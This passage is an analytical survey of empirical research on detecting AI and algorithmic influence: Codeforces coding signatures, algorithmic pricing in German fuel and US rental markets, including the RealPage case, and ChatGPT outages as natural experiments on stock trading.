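Yakura's group compared podcasts before and after ChatGPT's release without following individual speakers, so new shows could have contributed to the rise. Suppose "delve" appears in 2% of episodes, and existing shows keep using it at that rate. If new shows then make up a quarter of all episodes and use it in 5.5% of them, the overall rate rises to almost 2.9%, about 44% higher, though no one has changed their vocabulary. The rise remained after the researchers removed the ten shows that used "delve" most, but thousands of new shows with slightly different habits could still explain it. Timing limits this explanation, since the new shows would have had to start soon after the release. They could have done so, because ChatGPT also made it easier to start a podcast.

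*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) shows why it matters to follow the same people. Yao examined 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice problems and compete for ratings. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for three signs of it. Someone who submits code from a chatbot should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure.

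Yao compared users who entered their first rated contest after GitHub released its coding assistant Copilot in June 2021 with those who had done so by 2018. From before ChatGPT's release to after it, the newer group's rate of first-attempt solutions rose by 5.9 percentage points more than the older group's. The newer group's attempts per solved problem fell by a third of an attempt more, and its share of quick retries fell by 1.9 points more. All three differences suggest AI use, but the difference in quick retries changes sign without an adjustment for how much each person practised.

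Yao then followed 1,712 people who were active both before and after ChatGPT's release. They did not move towards the signature when ChatGPT came out. If anything, they solved slightly fewer problems at the first attempt and needed more tries. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from the people who joined later, not from established users changing their habits.

The newcomers may have differed because they learned to program with AI, but they were also beginners, whose practice would have changed as they gained experience. When Yao compared people at the same stage of their careers, those who had joined between 2019 and Copilot's release solved problems on the first attempt as often as those who joined after it. The newer group's advantage over the oldest was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to help, and absent on the easiest. Yao therefore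 does not claim that AI caused the shift.

An auditor who followed only established users could miss a chatbot's influence if it mainly shapes people who are still learning, because the influence would then enter the population through newcomers. Reporting change within the same people separately from change due to arrivals and departures would at least show which group to investigate. To find out whether AI had shaped the newcomers, a researcher would need to compare beginners who had access to it with similar beginners who did not.

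### A signature for choices

Yao's measure shows that a signature need not consist of words. For choices such as purchases or votes, it could be an option that a model recommends much more often than people would choose it on their own, and that people have no independent reason to favour. A model that recommends a cheap fund over an expensive one leaves no useful signature, because sensible investors do the same. A preference between two nearly identical funds would be better evidence of the model's influence.

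Suppose buyers split evenly between two such funds, A and B, and a chatbot recommends A 90% of the time. After the chatbot's release, A's share rises to 53%. The mixture formula gives (53 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 7.5%, so the rise is consistent with 7.5% of buyers following the chatbot and the rest choosing as before. With 10,000 purchases, the three-point rise is six times its standard error. For text, the formula estimates how much a model wrote, regardless of what people would have written without it. For fund purchases, the baseline already includes people who would have chosen A anyway, so if nothing else changed, the three-point rise is the chatbot's footprint.

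But an advertising campaign for A could have produced the same rise. Yakura's study suggests examining many choices instead of one. An auditor could calculate the equivalent of a GPT score for several hundred pairs of similar products by comparing how often the chatbot recommends each product with how often people bought it before the release. If the chatbot influences buyers, sales should shift most where its preference is strongest and hardly at all where it has none. An advertising campaign would be unlikely to match the chatbot's preferences across all the pairs.

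The auditor would also need purchase records from before the release that list the options the same way later records do, and a way to follow the same buyers over time. Yao's checks show how to test whether a signature reflects something other than AI influence. Before ChatGPT, highly rated programmers showed slightly less of the supposed AI signature than others, so it was not just a sign of skill. For funds, the auditor could check whether experienced investors preferred the chatbot's choices before it existed.

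A signature of this kind would mostly come from unimportant choices. Someone who lets a chatbot decide between two equivalent funds may ignore its advice on whether to invest at all. But it could still show which groups follow the chatbot, and therefore where to look for effects on larger decisions.

A model's influence may also remain detectable in people's choices longer than in their words, since buying a popular fund carries no stigma, but a new version of the model can still reverse its recommendations overnight. The auditor would have to ask each version the same questions many times while it is still available, because the auditor cannot tell from sales records alone what a withdrawn model recommended.

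## Pricing software in fuel and rental markets

Petrol stations and landlords advertise their prices but seldom disclose which software helped set them, so economists who study pricing software have first had to work out who uses it. In the pymetrics hiring data, by contrast, one known vendor produced every score.

A second problem is that pricing software can raise profits in two ways. It can help each seller respond faster to changes in demand, or it can weaken competition between sellers. Harrington (2024) points out that a supplier whose customers compete with one another may be inclined to weaken competition, because it can charge more for software that raises its customers' profits.

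### Inferring adoption from a station's behaviour

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the prices on to consumer apps. Trade publications suggest that AI pricing software became widely available to stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly at about that time.

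Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four economists behind the study, describe its method in an article of the same title. The researchers tracked how many times a day a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices reacted to shocks in the crude oil price and in the local weather. For each of these four behaviours, they tested every week as a possible turning point by calculating an F-statistic, which is larger when the behaviour before and after that week differs more, relative to its ordinary variation. If a station changed its price about five times a day until June 2017 and nine times a day afterwards, the F-statistic would peak in June.

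A single break could have many causes, such as a new manager. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter only if the strongest breaks in at least two behaviours fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

The timing of the breaks is better evidence than the 20% figure, because breaks found by chance would not cluster in the season when the software arrived. The F-statistic peaks somewhere even at a station that changed nothing. If the peaks for four behaviours fell at random over two years, at least two would be within four weeks of each other about 39% of the time, so the method depends on how large a break has to be to count.

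The method also can't identify which software each adopter uses. Two neighbouring adopters may share a supplier or use competing products, and only the first case involves a shared model. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software in the industry, partly to find out whether shared or competing software is responsible for the effect on prices.

### When all the local rivals adopt

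Stations choose whether to buy software, and an ambitious manager might both buy it and raise margins for other reasons. The researchers dealt with this by using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. They used the brand's share because its headquarters may subsidise software or train staff to use it, which makes adoption more likely for reasons unrelated to any one station.

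Suppose half of one brand's stations adopt the software and only a tenth of another's do, and average margins rise by 0.32 cents a litre more at the first brand. If the difference in adoption explains the whole gap, adoption raises margins by 0.32/0.4, or 0.8 cents a litre. The estimate would be wrong if the first brand had also changed its pricing policy at about the same time. In a working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used the quality of local broadband instead of brand-level adoption, since the software needs a good connection, and found similar but somewhat larger effects.

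According to Clark and Ershov, the version accepted for publication found that adoption raised margins by about 15%. To test whether weaker competition was the reason, the researchers compared stations with and without local competitors. Margins rose only at stations with competitors, whereas software that merely predicted demand better should also have helped stations without them. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and by almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

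According to the working paper, average margins in markets with two stations did not change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, which adds €1.60 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Better forecasting can't easily explain this pattern, because a single adopter should have benefited from it too. However, the software was not assigned at random, and competition may have been weakening for other reasons where both stations adopted it.

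The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Assad reported an effect of 28% for two-station markets in the first draft (2020), and the announcement of a talk by Ershov at MSI (2024) gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. The researchers also changed their method between versions, tracking three behaviours instead of four in the 2021 paper, which classified about 30% of stations as adopters.

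The 2021 paper also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit software that learns gradually. After adoption, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station whose cuts are always matched wins few customers by cutting, so prices can stay high without any agreement. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

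### Landlords who advertised their software

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, identified both which US landlords used pricing software and which product they used. They collected the names of property managers from archived surveys of a housing conference, the software companies' announcements of new customers, and social media. They then matched the managers to yearly rents and occupancy for 37,216 apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019.

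By 2019, about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments used pricing software. Nearly all of it was either YieldStar, made by the property software company RealPage, or Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017. The researchers counted 2.42 million apartments with the software, close to the 2.55 million implied by RealPage's disclosures. The main weakness of the data is that they record only each building's manager in 2019. A building that changed managers may therefore appear as an adopter too early, which would tend to understate the differences between adopters and others.

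Calder-Wang and Kim worked out how rents and occupancy should behave if the software helped each landlord respond to demand, and how they should behave if it set rents to maximise its users' combined profits.

| Comparison | Faster response, downturn | Faster response, boom | Joint pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters' rents compared with non-adopters' | Lower | Higher | The same or higher |
| Adopters' occupancy compared with non-adopters' | Higher | Lower | Lower |
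| Adopters' rents as more neighbours adopt | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Adopters' occupancy as more neighbours adopt | Falls | Rises | Falls |

One study of rental pricing software used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with non-adopters of similar quality in the same metropolitan area. Adopters charged about 3.8% less in 2009, during the recession (standard error 1.7 points), and about 2.7% more in 2015, during the recovery (standard error 0.5 points). The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence that adopters responded faster to market conditions, since joint pricing would not produce them. The evidence on occupancy is weaker, because adopters' occupancy in 2009 was only 0.4 points higher, which is within the margin of error.

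The higher rents in 2015 fit both explanations, so the researchers compared neighbourhoods with different numbers of adopters. Where the share of apartments using YieldStar was ten percentage points higher, YieldStar users charged about 0.4% more and their occupancy was about 0.4 percentage points lower. LRO users showed the same pattern where LRO was more common. A faster response to demand or an unrecorded rise in a neighbourhood's popularity would instead move rents and occupancy in the same direction.

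The other company's software serves as a placebo test. If neighbourhood characteristics explained the results, a YieldStar user's rents might also rise with the number of LRO users nearby. The researchers found no significant effect of this kind within census tracts. The results for larger ZIP-code areas were less clear, with significant effects on occupancy that had opposite signs for the two products.

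Higher costs could still explain the main pattern, because a landlord whose costs rise will charge more and fill fewer apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore regard the neighbourhood comparison as suggestive rather than conclusive.

### Testing for joint pricing

A hypothetical building has 100 tenants and earns $400 a month above cost on each. A $10 increase in monthly rent drives three tenants away. The landlord gains $970 a month from those who stay but loses $1,200 from those who leave, so the increase lowers profit. If one of the three moves to another building that uses the same software and also earns $400 per tenant, the two buildings together lose only $800, so the increase raises their combined profit.

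For a landlord with one building, the researchers' pricing condition reduces to

D + (p − c)∂D/∂p + τ Σ (pₖ − cₖ)∂Dₖ/∂p = 0

Here D is the number of tenants, p is the rent and c is the cost of housing one more tenant. The sum covers the other buildings that use the same software, and ∂Dₖ/∂p is the number of tenants that building k gains when this landlord raises the rent by a dollar. The landlord ignores the other buildings' profits if τ = 0 and values them as much as its own if τ = 1.

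Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters respond to prices in ten cities, using rents, occupancy and census data on which households live in which kinds of apartment. They did not observe landlords' costs, so they inferred them for each value of τ by subtracting the markup it implies from the rent.

Suppose two similar buildings charge $1,300 and $1,325, and the second has more close competitors using its software. If landlords price separately, the model might predict a markup of $300 for both, implying costs of $1,000 and $1,025. If they price jointly, the model might predict markups of $300 and $325, implying a cost of $1,000 for both. A building shouldn't cost more to run because its competitors use the same software. So if the costs implied by separate pricing rose with the number of such competitors across thousands of buildings, separate pricing would be the less plausible explanation.

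The researchers' test of this comparison gives a positive statistic when the data fit joint pricing better than separate pricing, and values above 1.96 are significant by the usual standard. For 2009 to 2017, the statistic for joint pricing was 2.21 among LRO users and 2.82 among YieldStar users, according to the paper's table of results (its text gives slightly higher values). For joint pricing between the two groups, it was only 0.46. After RealPage bought LRO, the statistic for full joint pricing among all its customers was 1.48, too low to distinguish joint from separate pricing.

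The test only shows which of two models fits better. It also depends on the assumption that changes in a building's unrecorded costs are unrelated to how closely it resembles its competitors. If maintenance wages rose fastest where many similar buildings used the same software, landlords pricing separately could produce the same result. The model is also static, so it leaves out the possibility that a landlord sensibly keeps an apartment empty this month because they expect stronger demand next month.

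RealPage's purchase of LRO could have been a natural experiment, since it joined two large groups of users in some places and changed little in others. Calder-Wang and Kim found that it had no significant effect on rents or occupancy. But RealPage kept the two systems and their databases separate, so this result is only weak evidence that sharing a supplier does not raise rents.

Even if users did price jointly, it may have been unintentional. The researchers suggest that software might underestimate how many tenants leave when rents rise, for instance because it compares rents and occupancy without allowing for changes in demand. Popular buildings have both high rents and few vacancies, so high rents would seem to drive away fewer tenants than they do. Software with this error would recommend excessive rents to all its users, which would look like coordination.

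### How much rents rose

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added an average of $24.90 a month to the rent of an adopter's apartment in 2019, or 1.4% of the average rent of $1,798. The effect is small partly because 79% of renters who leave a building in the data choose housing outside the data, such as smaller buildings, where the landlords who price jointly can't collect their rent.

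Calder-Wang and Kim give no standard error for the $24.90 a month figure. The middle half of local markets ranged from about $9 to $37, but that range measures how the effect varied between markets, not how uncertain the average is. Across all 4.2 million US apartments that use the software, $24.90 a month comes to about $1.25 billion a year, not the $1.5 billion printed in the paper. Their slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference lead with $53 a month. That figure assumes that all of RealPage's customers priced jointly after RealPage bought LRO, which the test could not confirm.

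The estimates are sensitive to how readily renters move. An elasticity of −3 means that a landlord loses 3% of its tenants when it raises rent by 1%. In the 2026 paper, the elasticity is −3.26 for a single building and −1.30 for all the buildings together. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) used −4.79 and −1.93, from an earlier draft of the same study. The council, which advised the US president, averaged the two elasticities, weighting them by the share of apartments using the software.

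When a quarter of apartments use the software, the average elasticity is −4.08 on the older figures and −2.77 on the newer ones. Under the textbook rule that a landlord's markup, as a share of rent, equals one divided by the absolute value of the elasticity, joint pricing would raise rents by 4.9% on the older figures and 8.5% on the newer ones. Both increases are several times the 1.4% from Calder-Wang and Kim's full model, which accounts for which buildings compete with each other.

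None of these figures measures the software's full effect, because each leaves out the effect of faster responses to demand. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) is likewise meant to isolate the cost of coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the software led adopters in Seattle to charge less on balance in 2009 but more in 2019, when coordination and faster responses to demand both pushed rents up. Non-adopters may also have raised their rents when adopters did, but the $24.90 estimate does not include those increases.

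### How often managers accepted the recommendations

RealPage's YieldStar software recommends rents, and the company stresses that property managers may follow, change or ignore them. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a report by the news organisation ProPublica that managers accept 80% to 90% of the recommendations. YieldStar's main screen offered managers two choices, "Accept Rates" or "Review Rates", which made accepting easy. In Germany, software developers say that most petrol stations let pricing software set prices without human intervention.

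Pricing software can influence a rent more when a manager rejects its recommendation than when the manager accepts it. If a manager would have charged $1,500 and accepts a recommendation of $1,505, the software has raised the rent by $5. If the same manager instead rejects a recommendation of $1,600 but settles on $1,550, the software has raised the rent by $50. To measure the effect, an auditor would need a record of the rents managers had planned to charge, or a comparison group of apartments priced without recommendations.

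### The case against RealPage

The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage on 23 August 2024, and added six large landlords in January 2025. The government's case relied on more than similar rents. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the complaint alleged that the software used private information that competing landlords had supplied, and included features that limited rent decreases and aligned prices. RealPage also allegedly hosted meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information.

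These allegations concern what RealPage built and what landlords told one another, which investigators can check in code, contracts and meeting minutes. Price data often cannot distinguish coordination from similar costs or good forecasts, but this evidence can help. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithm and say their results cannot establish whether anyone broke the law. They suggest that tests like theirs could help authorities decide when to demand access to it.

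No court has ruled on the government's allegations against RealPage. The company agreed to settle in November 2025, and the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) provides for a judgment without a trial, findings of fact or an admission of wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The same court had approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar in March (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). Nine states also settled with another landlord, LivCor, under a consent judgment filed in June (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2026).

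Renters have brought their own suits. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the court in the RealPage litigation chose to assess the alleged scheme under the "rule of reason", which weighs a practice's harms against its benefits. It declined to treat the scheme as ordinary price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects, partly because landlords had not fully delegated pricing to the algorithm and had not communicated directly. Estimates of the software's effect on rents matter more under the rule of reason.

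According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), RealPage will, under the settlement, stop using competitors' private information to calculate rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. It must also remove features that limit rent decreases, and the Justice Department requires it to accept a court-appointed monitor.

Pooled data can change rents even if nobody colludes, because a landlord who knows more about demand may choose a different price. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are trying to separate this effect from that of collusion. They calculate which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords set prices separately, whatever information they had about the market. Rents that no plausible cost could explain would point to collusion.

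The new restrictions may also allow a more direct test. Researchers could compare rents before and after RealPage changes its software, in neighbourhoods where many landlords use it and in similar ones where few do. If rents fell more where the software was common, that would suggest the banned data and features had kept them high. The comparison would not show the effect of the software as a whole, because landlords can still use it.

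## ChatGPT outages and stock trading

An unexpected ChatGPT outage interrupts use without anyone choosing to stop, whereas landlords who chose to buy pricing software may already have differed from those who did not. All ChatGPT users lose access at about the same moment and usually regain it within hours, before their savings or tastes have changed much. If trading changes when the chatbot fails and recovers when service resumes, the outage is a plausible cause. Outages can therefore provide the outside variation needed to address Manski's reflection problem, provided that they affect trading only through the loss of ChatGPT.

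An outage shows the effect of losing ChatGPT briefly, which may be much smaller than its full influence on trading. During an outage, an investor can still act on an answer from the night before, wait an hour for ChatGPT to return, or use Claude or Gemini instead.

### Less trading when ChatGPT was down

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that US stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles from the researchers' university differ on the size of the fall. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at roughly 6%.

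Eight outages is a small sample, no matter how many stocks the data include, because a quiet afternoon affects all stocks at once. If trading volume at a given time of day typically varies by 15% from one day to the next, the average over eight outages will typically be off by about 5% by chance (15%/√8).

The pattern of the fall in trading volume is more persuasive evidence of ChatGPT's influence than the size of the fall. Volume dropped about half an hour after ChatGPT failed, which suggests that investors were using it to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for those with more shares held by institutions that trade often. A slow afternoon of trading would not obviously affect these companies more than others.

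Cheng and colleagues also found signs that the missing trades had been well informed. Price impact, which is how far a stock's price moves in the direction of a trade shortly afterwards, fell during outages. Informed purchases tend to push prices up because dealers raise their prices when they suspect that a buyer knows something they don't. The variance of returns also fell during outages, and Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) reported in the working-paper version that the spread, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, narrowed.

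They then used the fall in each company's trading volume during outages to estimate how much its investors relied on ChatGPT. Companies whose investors relied on it more tended to have share prices that were more informative in the long run. This is weaker evidence than the outages provide, because these companies may differ from others in ways that also make their prices more informative.

### Twenty-one outages in five-minute intervals

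In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) used outages to look for herding among small investors. The sample contains 21 full outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. The overlaps lasted 16 to 390 minutes, and 11 of the outages fell in the months that Cheng and colleagues had studied.

If ChatGPT was down from noon to one o'clock on a Thursday, the study compares each five-minute interval in that hour with the same interval for the same stock on the previous five trading days. This accounts for lasting differences between stocks and for the usual patterns within a trading day. The data exclude stocks that small investors rarely trade, leaving 2,340 stocks and 1.56 million five-minute observations.

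Public trading records don't show which trades came from small investors, so Xiaoxue He identified them by price. Brokers often send small customers' orders to dealers who improve on the best quoted price by a fraction of a cent. A purchase at $20.008, slightly below a whole cent, therefore probably came from a small investor.

| Measure | Change during outages | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Small investors' trading volume | −5.6% | −2.30 |
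| Number of their trades | −6.3% | −2.40 |
| Size of their net order imbalance | +0.5 points | 1.36 |
| Variance explained by first common component, within industries | −6.7 points | −11.42 |
| Variance explained by first common component, whole market | −5.6 points | −3.09 |
| Firm-specific volatility | −12.1% | −4.02 |
| Industry volatility | −20.6% | −4.79 |
| Market volatility | −27.5% | −2.92 |
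| Price impact | −15% | −2.03 |

The first common component is the single pattern of price movements that explains the most variation across a set of stocks. Within industries, it explained 20.8% of the variation on ordinary days and 14.1% during outages. Across the whole market, it explained 17.0% and 11.4%. Volatility also fell during outages, and the part shared by all stocks fell by the largest percentage.

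Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer" that aligns small investors' mistakes, so that they move whole industries together.

### Trading less without trading differently

If ChatGPT pushes its users in one direction, small investors' purchases and sales should be more evenly balanced when it is down. The study measures the net imbalance as

(purchases − sales)/(purchases + sales)

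and ignores the sign to get its size. This is closely related to the standard herding measure H, and it is the study's most direct test of whether small investors trade in the same direction. The average size was 29%. During outages it rose slightly, though not significantly, whereas herding through ChatGPT should have made it fall.

The imbalance fluctuated about 1.3% more from one interval to the next during outages, and Xiaoxue He infers that ChatGPT normally steadies the flow of orders. But fewer trades could explain part of this increase. If n investors choose independently between buying and selling with even odds, the imbalance has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so 6.3% fewer trades would raise the standard deviation by about 3%. Chance accounts for only some of the fluctuation in real orders, so the total fluctuation would rise by less.

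Three measures of disagreement among investors also rose during outages. The first is small investors' turnover in a stock (the shares they trade as a fraction of all its shares) minus turnover across the market. It averages −1.16, so market turnover is much larger than the small investors' turnover. A 9% fall in market turnover would raise the measure by about 0.10, close to the reported increase of 0.107, even if nobody's opinion had changed. Cheng and colleagues found that trading fell by about 9%. The second measure is derived from the first and has the same weakness. The third, trading beyond what price movements would predict, does not have this weakness.

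The result for common components also has a problem. Xiaoxue He analysed a single window of intervals for each outage but combined up to five windows for ordinary days. Unrelated stocks can seem to move together by chance, especially over a short period. To correct for this, the study subtracts the variance that the first component would explain among simulated, unrelated stocks. But chance adds less when the common movement is already strong, so the correction is too large, and the error is greater for short windows.

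Suppose 30 stocks always have a correlation of 0.25 with one another. By standard approximations, the first component would explain about 31% of the variance over the 20 intervals of a 100-minute outage and 28% over the 100 intervals from the five ordinary days. For unrelated stocks, the figures would be about 15% and 8%. Subtracting these leaves 16% for the outage and 20% for the ordinary days, although the stocks move together just as much in both. Fifteen of the 21 outages were shorter than 100 minutes, which would make the error larger. Much of the reported fall could therefore come from the method.

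Another measure of co-movement, which compares each stock's returns with those of its industry or the market, avoids this problem because it treats each day separately. It was also lower during outages, but the evidence is marginal (t-statistics between −1.76 and −1.96). Without the five outages that began around the opening of trading, the overall version of this measure (t = −1.32) and volatility within five-minute intervals (t = −1.60) were no longer significant, although the estimates stayed about the same size.

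Thinner trading could also lower measured co-movement on its own, because the component analysis records missing returns as zero. If a share m of each stock's returns is missing at random, the measured correlation between two stocks falls from ρ to (1 − m)ρ. About 24% of the intervals for actively traded stocks had too few trades by small investors to enter the main sample. If the same intervals were missing from the component analysis, and outages raised their share to 27%, measured correlations would fall by about 4%. That is far less than the reported fall in co-movement, so window length is a greater concern than missing trades.

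As a placebo test, Xiaoxue He repeated the analysis as if each outage had happened a day earlier. Small investors' volume was about 190 shares lower per interval on those days, compared with 440 during the real outages. The placebo fall is not significantly different from zero, but if the two estimates are independent, it is not significantly different from the real fall either, because the gap between them is only about as large as its standard error. Since the placebo test uses the same number of observations, it appears to count the real outage among the ordinary days, which would make the placebo fall look smaller. The test also found no change in spreads, which supports the study's result for liquidity.

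### Busy days and comparison days

An important event might both lead people to overload ChatGPT and change how they trade. Providers seldom publish enough information to rule this out. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at AI and computing providers. For model outages that affected software developers, providers gave no cause in 95% of their reports. When they did give a cause, they blamed a cloud supplier in 27% of reports and too much demand in 19%. Xiaoxue He found causes for 11 of the 21 outages, such as software bugs and power failures, and none had a plausible connection with the stock market.

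The sample includes an outage on 8 November 2023, two days after OpenAI unveiled a new model at its first in-person event. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Resolves Periodic ChatGPT And API Outages Caused By DDoS Attacks* (2023) reports both high demand and an attack that flooded OpenAI's servers with traffic. Google's chatbot, then called Bard, also failed around the same time, and according to the news site PYMNTS, Anthropic's Claude had run short of capacity. Investors had fewer chatbots to switch to, so this outage is more useful for measuring the influence of AI in general than that of ChatGPT alone.

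Outages caused by heavy demand would probably hide the effects in these studies, because news important enough to overload ChatGPT would also tend to increase trading and volatility. The researchers found that both fell during outages. A failure at a cloud company could disrupt brokers as well as ChatGPT and so reduce trading directly, but Cheng and colleagues searched news reports and found no other services that had failed at the same times.

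The ordinary days used for comparison may be a bigger problem. For an outage on 20 March 2023, they were 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, the week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Markets were probably calmer on the 20th whether or not ChatGPT was working. On 26 December 2024, ChatGPT was down from two o'clock until the market closed at four. One of the comparison days was 18 December, when the US Federal Reserve announced an interest-rate decision at two o'clock and the S&P 500 index fell by almost 3%.

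Xiaoxue He repeated the analysis without outages that coincided with major economic announcements, but this check didn't remove turbulent comparison days. Two dates are unlikely to account for the whole 27.5% fall in market volatility, but their possible effect is a reason to test each outage's influence on the result. Such a test is especially important because the study's published robustness checks cover firm-specific and industry volatility but not market volatility.

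In Wu's study of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain, the estimated fall in liquidations during outages depended on the comparison days. In a liquidation, a trader repays part of a risky loan in return for discounted collateral. A group of active traders made 51% as many liquidations during outages when compared with the five days before each outage (95% confidence interval 18% to 151%), and 24% as many when compared with the same weekday in earlier weeks (11% to 65%). The first result is compatible with no change, while the second would count as a clear fall. Much of the difference arose because the two methods had usable comparison days for different sets of outages. When Wu used the same 73 outages for both, the figures were 33% and 37%. Wu does not settle what caused the fall, because liquidations depend on sudden price changes, which may have been rarer during the outages by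 chance.

Wu also made a comparison that depends less on market conditions. The number of blockchain traders who released new trading programs was a third lower than usual both on the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic and two days later. The number who released other kinds of program barely changed, and existing bots traded as usual. A general disruption would probably have affected all three, so the traders seem to have relied on AI to write code but not to run it. The lower number two days later also suggests that an outage can affect what people do after service returns, which comparisons limited to the outage itself would miss.

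### When the broker fails instead

Brokerage outages stop customers from trading, while a ChatGPT outage takes away only a source of advice. *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2022) compared outages at Robinhood, an app popular with inexperienced investors, with outages at traditional brokers. In stocks popular with small investors, Robinhood outages reduced order imbalances and volatility and made trading cheaper. Outages at traditional brokers had the opposite effects.

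Eaton and colleagues conclude that inexperienced investors herd. Dealers who buy from a crowd of sellers are left holding shares that may lose value, so they charge more to trade. When the Robinhood crowd stops trading, dealers face less of this risk.

ChatGPT outages likewise lowered volatility and trading costs, but they did not reduce the imbalance between small investors' purchases and sales, so the evidence for herding is considerably weaker than it was for Robinhood. ChatGPT's influence could still have been too small to detect, since many small investors don't use it and those who do can trade without it. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) surveyed 2,175 small investors and found that nearly half had used generative AI, mostly to gather and interpret information.

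ChatGPT outages are a better natural experiment than brokerage outages in that they are less likely to coincide with turbulent markets. Heavy trading strains brokers' systems. WatersTechnology's *As data volumes explode, expect more outages* reports that market data reached an unprecedented rate during the sell-off of August 2024, and that such surges tend to cause outages. Stock traders are only a small part of ChatGPT's users, so a surge in their use is less likely to bring it down.

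### Better information or shared overreaction

The two ChatGPT studies report similar facts but interpret them differently. Trading, price impact and volatility all fell during outages. Cheng and colleagues conclude that there were fewer well-informed trades, while Xiaoxue He concludes that fewer investors were overreacting together. Dealers lose money to both informed traders and crowds, so they may charge less when either group is absent. Co-movement doesn't show which interpretation is right either. If ChatGPT helps investors respond quickly to news about a whole industry, the industry's stocks will move together more closely when ChatGPT is working, even if every trade is sensible.

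Later price movements can distinguish the two explanations. If sellers know something, the price should fall and stay down, but if they are overreacting, it should recover. Xiaoxue He found that on ordinary days, heavy selling by small investors was followed by lower prices over the next 15 minutes and higher prices over the next three to five days, which suggests overreaction. During outages, this pattern weakened or reversed.

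The evidence that outages changed what follows selling is mixed. The study estimated this effect over seven periods, from five minutes to five days, and none of the estimates is significant at the 5% level. Over five days, the placebo test produced a larger estimate (0.51) than the real outages did (0.29). The evidence is stronger for the part of selling not explained by recent orders and price changes, for which the three-day estimate is clearly significant (t = 2.79).

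The estimates for buying support the opposite conclusion. During outages, heavy buying by small investors was followed by lower returns over the next three days (t = −2.79), although the paper's text reports no significant effect for buying. If this result is reliable, small investors timed their purchases better when ChatGPT was available, which fits Cheng and colleagues' account.

Other research also links generative AI to better-informed trading. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned risk-adjusted annual returns three to five percentage points higher than other funds, and used ChatGPT outages to help identify the effect. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that AI use was associated with both more informed trading and lower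 liquidity, so lower trading costs during outages do not by themselves show that herding has stopped. Trading also does not always become cheaper when ChatGPT is unavailable. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that spreads widened when Italy banned ChatGPT.

Both accounts could be right at different times. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI gives investors better information but also makes their errors more alike as more people use it. Prices become more accurate at first, then less accurate. In the paper's data, the gains at companies more exposed to ChatGPT peaked in October 2023, about ten and a half months after its launch. All the outages that Cheng and colleagues studied came before then, but seven of the 21 in Xiaoxue He's sample came afterwards. If shared errors grew with adoption, those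 seven outages should show the strongest signs of herding. Seven events would give only a rough answer, but the comparison needs no new data.

### Whether investors follow the model's reading

Trades that match what a model would recommend are more distinctive evidence of its influence than a change in trading volume. Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou had ChatGPT analyse 19 years of earnings calls, in which company executives discuss results with investors. They named its assessment of each call "AI sentiment" and checked whether people traded in line with it.

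Professional short sellers, who bet on falling prices, already traded in line with AI sentiment before ChatGPT's release, while small investors did not. After the release, small investors' alignment increased and short sellers' decreased, according to Renmin Business School's *AI (ChatGPT) Democratization and Trading Inequality* (2025). Martin told Koziatek (*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors*, 2025) that small investors' alignment "almost went away" during ChatGPT outages.

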